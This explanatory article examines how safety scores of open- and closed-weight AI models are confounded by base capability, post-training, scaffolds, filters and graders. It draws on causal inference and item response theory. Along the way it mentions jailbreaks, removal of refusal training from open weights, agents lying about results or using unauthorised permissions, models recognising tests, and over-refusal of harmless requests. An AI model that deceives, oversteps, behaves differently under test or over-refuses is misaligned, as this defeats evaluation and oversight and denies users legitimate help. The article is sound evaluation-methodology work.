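# Base capability and post-training in safety comparisons of open and closed AI models

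## What is being compared when two AI models take the same safety test?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something harmful, or does it when given the chance. Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Government institutes and academic groups run them on models built by others and often publish the scores side by side, which readers take as a ranking. Many of these rankings compare open-weight models with closed-weight ones. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service.

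A safety ranking lists a score for each model, but that score depends on more than the model. Suppose a tester sets up a practice server with a known flaw and sends a request to break in and read out the password in a certain file. Five layers lie between the request and the score, and two models can differ in all of them.

### From the request to the mark

Pretraining supplies most of a model's raw knowledge. Over weeks or months, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model. If the data included plenty of code, network manuals and accounts of past break-ins, the base model has probably absorbed much of what the task needs. But it is hard to instruct because it continues text, so it may answer the tester's request with more requests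 of the same sort. Developers can also limit what the base model learns by excluding material from the data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, describes a filter that removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data.

Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers show the model worked examples, reward answers that human raters like, and reward correct solutions to problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics or code. This stage adds capabilities as well as the safety behavior people often associate with it. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models to reason step by step and to use a web browser and a Python interpreter, but also to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. Post-training therefore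 makes a model better at the practice server task, but may also make the model refuse it.

A closed-weight service may block a request before it reaches the model. It can run a classifier over incoming prompts, filter the answers and watch accounts for signs of misuse. These are system-level safeguards, as opposed to model-level safeguards, which training puts into the weights. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the distinction with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. A tester who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine has no system-level safeguards unless they add them. For this reason, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card", and warned that some businesses would have to add safeguards to match those in its service.

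Breaking into a server takes many steps, and a model by itself only produces output. A program called the scaffold runs the model's commands, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Results also depend on settings such as the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during an attempt. The gpt-oss models also have three levels of reasoning effort, which the tester sets with a keyword, and are designed for a particular chat format that omits the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI calls correct use of that format critical for getting the best performance, so a careless tester can get a worse agent from the same weights.

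The last component is the grader, the program or person that turns the record of an attempt into a score. A few lines of code can grade the practice server task, since the password either appears in the answer or does not. Even in simple cases, testers must choose carefully what to check. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Requests for dangerous advice are harder to grade because no string of characters marks a harmful answer, so testers often use another language model as the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe any such judge as a stand-in, often a poor one, for the criteria the tester cares about. A faulty grader or task can also reduce a score to zero. Anthropic advises that when today's strongest models never succeed over many attempts,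 this is most often a sign of a broken task.

### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer | The developer, until release; after that anyone can train the released weights further |
| Post-training | The developer; users only where the developer offers fine-tuning | The developer first, then anyone who holds the weights |
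| System-level safeguards | The developer | Whoever runs the model |
| Scaffold | The tester, or the developer if the test uses a finished product | The tester, or the maker of the product under test |
| Grader | The tester | The tester |

The two columns simplify a scale of access. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can use, through apps, programming interfaces and paid fine-tuning, to downloadable weights and then weights with training data and code. Most open-weight models don't reach that last level, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for them. The labels also don't show which protections were in place during a test. A hosting company can add filters to an open-weight model, and a closed-weight developer can turn off its filters for a trusted tester.

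Whether a model is open or closed does determine who can remove its protections. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusal training is part of the published weights, but people who have them can often reverse it easily, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

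Closed weights also create a difficulty for testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. They propose three levels of access, from "black-box" access with minimal information to "white-box" access with comprehensive information. With black-box access, a tester may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate filter.

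### Three kinds of safety test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a harmful task, such as breaking into the practice server. A high score is bad news, or at least a reason for stronger protection. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the purest version, a "maximal capability" evaluation. Testers run it before the developer adds safety guardrails, and they may use fine-tuning, careful prompting and scaffolds to find the upper limit of what the model can do. This is called elicitation. A low score is only as reassuring as the elicitation was good, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

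A safeguard test gives a model a request it should refuse and measures whether the model, or the system around it, does so. A higher score is better if it counts refusals, but many tables count successful misuse instead, so a lower score is better. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the scope of such tests broadly, including measures that stop users from getting harmful output from the system, measures that keep some people from getting access, and maintenance that keeps both effective as new attacks appear. Counting refusals alone is a weak measure of safety because a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would get a perfect score. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies nonetheless equate safety with refusal, a view that other researchers increasingly dispute.

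Some safety tests measure what a model does of its own accord, without anyone asking it for harm. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job, such as tidying a company's files, where it could lie about the result or use a permission that nobody granted, and counts how often it does. A high count means the model is prone to deceive or overstep. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind and a dozen or so other institutions, distinguished these "alignment evaluations" from tests of dangerous capability. Both are needed, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), because a capability makes a harm possible, while the model's propensity to use it affects how likely the harm is. Capability can still affect the results of a propensity test, since a weak agent may leave the permission unused only because it never found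 it. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues, which makes a clean record weaker evidence than it looks.

### Compliance rate and attack success rate

The compliance rate is the share of requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. Whether a rate is too high or too low depends on the requests. A rate of 30% is alarming if the requests are for help with weapons, but if they are harmless questions that only sound dangerous, it suggests that the model refuses far too much.

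The attack success rate applies once somebody has reworded or disguised the requests to get past the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, defines it for a given attack as

$$ASR = \frac{N_{\text{violating, attack}}}{N_{\text{evaluated, attack}}}$$

where the numerator counts the responses under attack that the grader classed as violating, and the denominator counts all the responses under attack that it judged. The benchmark pairs this with a baseline unsafe-response rate, the same fraction for the original, undisguised prompts. The pairing matters. Imagine two models that both show an attack success rate of 30%, one from a baseline of 2% and the other from a baseline of 28%. The attack accounts for nearly all of the first model's failures. It added only two percentage points to the second's, because that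 model already gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the undisguised prompts.

On harmful requests, the baseline rate is closely related to the compliance rate, but the two can differ. A model may comply with a harmful request but produce something useless, or refuse in its first sentence and then give the dangerous detail anyway. Some benchmarks account for this in their grading. StrongREJECT, for example, assesses how useful an answer to a forbidden request would be, according to the survey of earlier work in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

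The number of attempts can change an attack success rate as much as the model does. If an attack works one time in ten, and the tester counts a success when any of ten independent tries works, the rate rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with the same model and the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-ten rate fails the first condition, even if the grader is very good.

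### One low score, three causes

In a hypothetical hacking test with twenty practice servers, three models each break into two. Model A tries all twenty but gets stuck on eighteen because it does not understand the servers' flaws. Model B breaks into two and declines to attempt the rest. Model C understands the flaws, but the tester's scaffold cuts off the output of every command after a few lines, usually before the line the model needs.

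All three models would show 10% in a results table, but their risks are quite different. Anyone who removes model B's refusals gets whatever skill lies behind them, which the test hardly measured. With open weights, removing the refusals may take only a little further training, while with closed weights the attacker has to get past the developer's protections. Model C becomes more dangerous once somebody repairs the scaffold. Only model A's 10% comes close to describing its ability, which further training could still raise.

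Reading the transcripts helps because refusals and truncated output are visible there. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists consistent prompting and distinguishing capability limits from safety refusals among the practices that make comparisons between models more accurate. But the cause of a failure is not always clear from the transcripts, because a vague, half-finished attempt is about as consistent with inability as with reluctance. AISI acknowledges a similar ambiguity in its simulated attacks, where a run may stall because the model lacks hacking skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan.

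Real models are harder to sort than A, B and C because two models from different developers usually differ in several layers at once, a problem statisticians call confounding. When an open-weight model ranks below a closed-weight one, the gap may come from differences in their pretraining or later training, from protections around only one of them, or from how the tester ran them. With only a single score for each model, a reader can't tell how much each cause contributed.

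## When is a difference between two models confounded?

Confounding arises when something causes both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, gives the example of a researcher who asks whether one pedestrian's looking up at the sky makes others look up too. She finds that people tend to look up together, but they also look up at a thunderous noise, so the noise could explain the whole pattern even if nobody copied anyone. Watching more pedestrians would not settle the question, because the association would persist in a sample of any size. An experiment would settle it if a coin toss, rather than the noise, decided when the first pedestrian looked up.

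In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. The arrow from the first pedestrian to the second represents the effect the researcher wants to estimate. The noise has an arrow to each pedestrian, which creates a "backdoor path" from the first pedestrian back to the noise and on to the second. If the researcher measured the noise, she can block this path by comparing only moments with equal noise.

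### A diagram for open and closed models

Publishing a model's weights does not itself change its answers. The downloaded weights are the same ones the developer was running, so under the same settings they produce the same answers, apart from the usual randomness. Yet readers of many safety rankings treat the type of release (open-weight or closed-weight) as the cause of the score.

A gap in scores must therefore have another cause. The developer belongs at the top of the diagram because its money, staff and strategy affect both whether it publishes weights and the model's size, training data, post-training and release date, all of which are tied to the score. Closed models are often larger and more heavily fine-tuned, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). *The Open-Weight Problem*, a commentary on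 biosecurity, puts the average lag of open-weight models at roughly three months. A smaller, older model would probably do worse on a hacking test even if its developer had kept the weights secret.

The decision to publish weights does cause some differences between open and closed models. A developer that publishes weights gives up control over access, so in tests that include system-level safeguards, the closed model will usually have more of them. Those safeguards are then a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Training can also be a mediator if a developer removes hazardous material from the data because it intends to publish. An estimate of the effect of publishing should include these differences, but an estimate of what the bare models can do has to exclude them.

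The simplest way to block a backdoor path is to compare models that match on the confounding variable. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tests whether a safety score can distinguish models with intact refusals from "abliterated" ones, which have had their refusals removed. It compares only models of the same size, to keep differences in capability from being mistaken for differences in safety. With the study's large model as both auditor and judge, the scores separated the two kinds almost perfectly at all three sizes (0.98 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Size is easy to match, but outsiders can't match two commercial models on training data that neither developer has disclosed.

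When analysts can't measure a confounder, they can sometimes adjust for a variable that tracks it. Release date doesn't directly affect a model's score, but it roughly tracks the computing power and training methods that developers had at the time. Comparing models of the same age can therefore remove some of the bias from those factors. If the analyst has already measured and adjusted for them, the date may add nothing. *Causal Inference* calls "confounder" a relative notion because whether a variable is one depends on what else the analyst has adjusted for.

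### Each release reveals one combination

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, write $Y(a)$ for the outcome a system would produce if its developer set some choice to $a$. In their example, a program sends each user's question to one of several models and tends to send the hard ones to a larger model. The larger model may then look worse in the logs only because it got harder questions. The developer wants to know how each model would have done on all the questions, which the logs don't show directly.

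For a safety score the choice has at least three parts, so the notation becomes $Y(b, p, s)$, with $b$ for the base model, $p$ for the post-training and $s$ for the scaffold. Here $s$ also covers the filters and settings in force during the run, and we assume that the tasks and the grader stay the same. Testing models A and B as released gives $Y(b_A, p_A, s_A)$ and $Y(b_B, p_B, s_B)$. Two options for each of three parts make eight combinations, and the ranking contains only these two. A reader who wants to know which part made the difference needs some of the other six, such as $Y(b_A, p_B, s_A)$, the score of A's base model with B's post-training and A's scaffold.

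A few of the six are feasible. A tester can often put both models in the same scaffold, and anyone with open weights can train them further, but must start from the released version unless the developer also published the base. Putting B's post-training on A's base would normally require both developers' help. With a closed service, the tester doesn't fully control even $s$. Hidden system prompts, filters or web search may have shaped the answers, so outsiders can't reliably attribute them to the language model inside. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. The model may also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

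Medicine has the same difficulty, since no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. Trials address this by assigning many patients at random and comparing averages. No one randomly assigns developers to publish or withhold their weights, and a ranking of ten or twenty models includes few models to average over. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which sets out public evidence on ten leading models, therefore presents its comparison as descriptive and reserves causal conclusions for tests under a common protocol with fixed model versions. More test questions would make the two observed scores more precise but would not provide scores for the other six combinations.

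### Four target questions

*Causal Inference* explains that the phrase "the effect of aspirin" is meaningless unless one specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. The question "Which model is safer?" is also meaningless unless it is made similarly specific. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to learn its estimand, or target. The analyst has to choose it because, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns, "a dataset does not determine its own estimand". Makers of safety benchmarks often leave the choice open. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 79 (38%) of the benchmarks it reviewed tied their definitions to an established framework, outside regulation or societal standard, and that scoring schemes rarely specified what real-world quantity they approximate.

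At least four targets are plausible when somebody compares an open-weight model with a closed-weight one:

- **Risk as deployed** is how much harm people could get from each model in the form they actually use. It compares $Y(b_A, p_A, s_A)$ with $Y(b_B, p_B, s_B)$, where each $s$ has to match the real product. Testing through a programming interface may not be enough. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that evaluators should also test the deployed interfaces and check whether their safety mechanisms hold.
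- **Risk after modification** is what each model could do for somebody determined to change it. The attacker now chooses $p$, within some budget of money and skill. With open weights that means almost any further training, and with closed weights only what the service allows.
- **Potential of the base** is what pretraining made possible. It compares $Y(b_A, p^*, s^*)$ with $Y(b_B, p^*, s^*)$, where the stars mark one post-training method and one scaffold for both models.
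- **Effect of post-training** is what the later training did. It compares $Y(b, p_A, s)$ with $Y(b, p_B, s)$ on a single base.

The same factor can change roles from one target to the next.

| Target question | Difference in base capability | Difference in refusal training | Difference in filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk as deployed | Part of the answer | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
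| Risk after modification | Part of the answer | Counts only as far as it survives the attack | Counts for the closed model; an attacker can run open weights without filters |
| Potential of the base | The answer | Hold fixed | Hold fixed |
| Effect of post-training | Hold fixed | Part of the answer | Hold fixed |

Base capability confounds a comparison of two developers' post-training if the developer with the stronger base model also post-trains differently. But someone deciding whether to allow a model on a company network would not want to adjust for base capability, because a more capable model can do more damage there.

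*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of animal-related risk factors for childhood diarrhea in western Kenya, explains why one analysis often can't estimate the effects of two risk factors. If one factor confounds the effect of a second, the second lies on the causal path from the first to the disease, so each effect needs its own regression with its own controls. Suppose that developers put more refusal training into models with stronger bases. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of refusal training should compare models with equally strong bases, but should not control for refusal training when estimating the total effect of a stronger base, because the extra training is one of that base's effects.

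Testing models at different stages also confounds comparisons. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) observes that companies and outside evaluators often test a model before or after safety measures are applied, but rarely both. Comparing one developer's pre-mitigation results with another's post-mitigation results violates Chouldechova and colleagues' requirement that the underlying quantities be comparable.

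### Capability times compliance

The choice of target can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a model's capability is the share of harmful tasks it completes when it tries, and its compliance is the share it tries. If the two can be multiplied, their product is the rate of harmful success, which *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) also uses as a proxy.

| | Capability | Compliance | Harmful success as released | Harmful success at full compliance |
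|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

As released, model B is more dangerous than model A because it attempts three times as many tasks, which outweighs its having half the capability. If someone removes all the refusals, compliance rises to 1 for both models and A becomes twice as dangerous as B. The first ranking is correct for risk as deployed, and the second is approximately correct for risk after modification, at least if the attacker can remove refusals without reducing the model's capability.

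Capability's contribution to the released gap depends on whether capability or compliance is changed first. Harmful success, the product of the two, rises by 0.08 from A to B. If capability falls first, from 0.8 to 0.4, while compliance stays at A's 0.2, the product falls from 0.16 to 0.08, so capability contributes −0.08. Raising compliance to 0.6 then lifts the product to 0.24, a contribution of +0.16. If compliance rises first, the product goes from 0.16 to 0.48, a contribution of +0.32. The drop in capability then lowers it to 0.24, so capability contributes −0.24, three times its contribution in the first order.

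Economists faced this problem when they tried to split wage gaps between groups into a part due to qualifications and a part due to discrimination. A common remedy is to average over every possible order of the factors. The two factors here have two possible orders, and the averages are −0.16 for capability and +0.24 for compliance, which again add up to 0.08. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that this average can be derived from the Shapley value, a rule based on formal axioms, and does not depend on how the analyst numbers the factors.

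Naszodi (2021) criticizes the average in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, preferring to change each factor alone and report the remainder as a joint effect. In the example, this gives −0.08 for capability, +0.32 for compliance and −0.16 for the joint effect. Naszodi compares this to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure of the drink to one of them is arbitrary. Harmful success is similar because a model must both attempt the task and have the skill to complete it.

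*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that the two orders can give the same effect opposite signs. Its example is the gap in death rates between men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's condition on admission added 2.1 percentage points to the gap when women were the reference group and subtracted 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Averaging the two results would hide the change of sign, so the paper recommends reporting both. The sign also reversed more often with more flexible statistical models than with plain linear regression.

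In the example of models A and B, capability's share of the difference is negative in either order, because a product of positive numbers falls when one of them falls. Only the size of the share depends on the order. The −0.08 is the effect of a drop to B's capability on a model that refuses as often as A, and the −0.24 is the effect of the same drop on a model that refuses as rarely as B. A reader with a specific situation in mind should probably use the figure that fits it, since the average of −0.16 describes neither.

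### When the two do not multiply

Harmful success always equals compliance times the success rate on the tasks a model attempts. The example also assumes that this success rate would stay the same if the model attempted every task, which may not be true. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and model A attempts 20 and completes 16, a success rate of 0.8. If the 80 it refuses are mostly harder, it might complete only 24 of them. At full compliance its score would then be 40 out of 100, equal to model B's 0.4, and the reversal would disappear. If a model refuses tasks that it would find easy, the assumption could instead underestimate its score at full compliance.

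Measuring capability and compliance more cleanly would still not show how much of the gap comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Refusal training acts mainly on compliance, but post-training also adds capability, so part of A's 0.8 may come from post-training. If A's base would reach a capability of only 0.5 with B's post-training, then A's own post-training accounts for 0.3 of its 0.4 lead at full compliance, and its stronger base accounts for 0.1. Attributing the whole lead to better pretraining would then overstate pretraining's contribution fourfold.

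The format of a test can make this worse. Michaelov and colleagues discuss two ways to test a model's grammar. A researcher can check whether the model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical faulty one, or can show it both sentences and ask which is correct. Asking also tests whether the model can answer questions, which favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so the resulting capability score partly reflects post-training. Asking is often the only option for closed models, because their providers generally don't reveal the probabilities of sentences the researcher chooses.

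### Adjusting for too much

If two models differ in capability, an analyst can compare models with equal capability scores or control for the score in a regression. Either correction is sound if the score measures the base model's capability. But most published scores come from the finished model, after the post-training whose effect the analyst may be trying to estimate. Adjusting for such a score can remove part of that effect, an error known as over-adjustment.

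In this example, two courses of post-training are applied to the same base model. After light post-training, the model has a capability of 0.4 and a compliance of 0.6, so its harmful success rate is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A longer course teaches it to use hacking tools and also to refuse more often, which raises capability to 0.8 and lowers compliance to 0.4. Harmful success rises by 0.08 to 0.32, so the longer training made the model more dangerous. If an analyst adjusts for capability by setting it to 0.8 in both cases, harmful success instead appears to fall from 0.48 to 0.32. The adjustment makes the longer training look safer because it removes the increase in capability through which that training raised harmful success.

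*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an estimated effect, although epidemiologists often assume it can only shrink one. Smit and colleagues simulated data in which education reduced smoking, smoking raised the risk of breast cancer, and education also raised the risk by other routes. Higher education increased the risk by about 2 percentage points in total, but adjusting for smoking, as many researchers do by habit, raised the estimate to 13. The estimate shrinks when the effect through the mediator and the effect through the other paths have the same direction, and it grows or changes sign when their directions are opposite. The effects are also opposed when post-training adds both skill and refusals.

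Adjusting for the finished model's capability can be appropriate. An analyst who wants to know only how much post-training changed willingness to help can deliberately hold capability equal, though this requires further assumptions. The choice is harder when comparing post-training across different base models, because the finished model's score is both a proxy for base capability and a result of post-training. The analyst should adjust for the first but not the second. Adjusting for the score therefore removes some bias and adds some, and the analyst can't tell from the score alone which amount is larger. A score taken before post-training would avoid this conflict, but getting one requires access to the base model.

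Controls chosen because they correlate with the score can still bias a comparison. *Causal Inference* describes variables that look like confounders because they correlate with both the treatment and the outcome, but adjusting for them creates bias where none existed. This can happen through a common effect. Suppose that people adopt a model either because it is very capable or because it seldom refuses, which makes popularity a common effect of the two traits. In a ranking limited to popular models, the weak ones will then tend to be permissive, since otherwise few people would use them, so capability will correlate with caution even if the two are unrelated among all models.

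Later analyses of safety scores use regression and related methods to remove the influence of general capability, and their tables list a coefficient for every variable. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) cautions against interpreting all these coefficients the same way. A control variable is included to block a backdoor path for one effect, and its own coefficient has a causal meaning only under much stronger conditions. So a regression of harmful success on post-training method that controls for base capability may estimate the effect of the method correctly and still misestimate the effect of base capability.

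## How much of a safety score is general capability, and can statistics remove it?

A safety score partly measures general capability if stronger models do better on the test simply because they know more or reason better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common this is. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. The results are dated, because the newest models in the study came out in the first half of 2024, and all of them were open-weight. The method is still worth following step by step, since later attempts to adjust safety scores for capability involve the same choices.

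### One capability score from twelve tests

The analysis starts with a table, or matrix, $B$. Each row is a model, each column is a capability benchmark (a standard set of questions with a scoring rule), and each cell holds a score. The twelve benchmarks include tests of mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.

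Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights form the first principal component, $PC_1$, and multiplying a model's row by them gives its capability score:

$$C_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others. A single weighted sum of the scores therefore accounted for 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which are post-trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. On this sum, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

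The last step is to compute each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score, after flipping the benchmark's scale if necessary so that higher means safer. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Among chat models, the twelve capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark at that level is about as close to general capability as another capability benchmark would be. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low.

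The results for chat models varied widely. The last column repeats the calculation with the computing power used in training, which was available for 21 of the 26 models.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
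| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Squaring the correlation between two rankings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. By that measure, general capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in ETHICS scores, three-quarters in WMDP's hazardous-knowledge scores and only a tenth in resistance to human-written jailbreaks, so the share depends on the benchmark. The correlation for WMDP is negative because the benchmark tests knowledge and counts ignorance as safe.

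### Base models and chat models

The pattern was mostly similar among base models. Sycophancy had a correlation of −0.66 with capability, almost the same as among chat models, while the correlations for TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were somewhat lower, at 0.70 and 0.64.

The difference between base and chat models was larger when models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge model scored them only for truth. The correlation was 0.75 among base models but 0.33 among chat models. One likely reason is that a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and post-training can teach even a weak model to give it. When the score also required an informative answer, the correlation among chat models rose to 0.73.

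The capability scores also depend on the stage of training. Among base models, Qwen-1.5 72B (2.14) ranked well above Llama-3 8B (0.43). Among chat models, Llama-3 8B Instruct (1.10) ranked above Qwen-1.5 72B Chat (0.76). Ren and colleagues ran the two analyses separately, so only the order within each is meaningful. The change in order is a rank reversal, which means that two models swapped places when a named condition changed, here the stage of training. Either post-training altered what the models could do, or the chat versions handled the test formats differently. Adjusting a safety score for a chat model's capability score therefore removes more than the effect of pretraining, and risks the over-adjustment described in the previous section.

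### A property can improve with capability and still be real

If a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, its users are safer, so it would be odd to dismiss the improvement because it came with general knowledge.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this. If a benchmark captures a property that matters and correlates strongly with capability, they expect more capable models to have more of that property. They argue that developers will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability would not solve, and developers should not claim progress on safety for gains that scale alone would have brought. They add that the same increase in capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful for building weapons, so overall risk may not fall. A low correlation with capability also does not show that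 a benchmark is good.

Here too, whether to remove capability from a safety score depends on the question being asked. A hospital choosing a model can ignore where its accuracy came from, but a comparison of developers' safety training has to account for how much of it came from general capability.

The correlations also depend on which models were tested. These ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, so their capability varied widely. Among models of similar capability, the same benchmark could show a far weaker correlation. The 0.82 correlation for ETHICS doesn't mean that capability accounts for two-thirds of the gap between two particular models.

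### Subtracting capability

*Safetywashing* stops at correlations. An analyst who wants to remove capability can go a step further and fit a regression line through the scores:

$$S_i = \alpha + \beta C_i + r_i$$

Here $S_i$ is model $i$'s safety score, $C_i$ is its capability score, and the residual $r_i$ is how far the model lies above or below the line. Suppose the line predicts a safety score of 70 for model A and 50 for the less capable model B, and they score 72 and 60. A leads by 12 points on the raw scores, but B leads after the adjustment, with a residual of +10 against A's +2.

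B's +10 residual contains everything that the capability score does not predict, including the effects of filters, the tester's settings and the grader's mistakes, so it is not a measure of safety training alone. If developers with stronger models also do more refusal training, the slope can absorb part of that training's effect.

### Item response theory

Both the raw score and the regression treat a benchmark's questions as interchangeable. Item response theory (IRT), a method from human testing, estimates how much each question reveals. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, apply its two-parameter version to six safety benchmarks. The probability that model $m$ responds safely to question $j$ is

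$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model's ability is $\theta_m$. The question's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a safe response has a probability of one half. The question's discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply it separates models on either side of that point. If $a_j = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty responds safely 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it does so 27% of the time. If $a_j = 3$, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much more informative. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the table of responses.

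The term "ability" comes from exams, where it means getting the answer right. In these benchmarks it means responding safely, which on WMDP means getting the answer wrong, so a model that knows no biology would have a high "safety ability" on that test.

IRT doesn't remove general capability from a benchmark. On all six benchmarks, ranking models by estimated ability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by raw score (Spearman correlations of 0.97 or more). But IRT can distinguish between models whose raw scores are similar. On one set of hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. IRT can also place models on one scale when they have answered different questions, which is useful for comparing models over time. The US government has used it to estimate how many months some models lag behind others.

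### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by two independent researchers and two from AISI, collected responses from up to 192 open-weight and closed-weight chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, which gave each chat model one ability estimate per benchmark. To find out what the benchmarks have in common, they then used factor analysis on the 134 chat models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved variables that could produce the correlations among the estimates.

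One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three after the benchmarks that went together:

- **Refusal strictness** links three tests of refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. That benchmark consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores by answering them.
- **Truthfulness** links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that a model should decline.
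- **Contextual harm** links AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions.

Within the first factor, scores on two of the refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The scores therefore partly cancel out when the three benchmarks are averaged, and if an average includes more refusal tests than over-refusal tests, a model can raise its score by refusing indiscriminately.

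The number of factors is less certain than the 77% makes it seem. Two factors fit best by some statistical criteria, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. They also describe the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks moved together, and the names have not yet been validated with other evidence.

None of this shows how much of each factor comes from base capability, because the eight benchmarks include no test of general capability and all the models had already gone through post-training. The truthfulness factor could be largely knowledge, given TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability in the older study, but Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test, which points towards post-training. Refusal strictness seems to come from post-training, since developers train models to refuse, but the factor analysis would look the same if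 strictness had another source. A better test would add general-capability benchmarks to the eight and also run the whole set on the base versions, where developers have published them.

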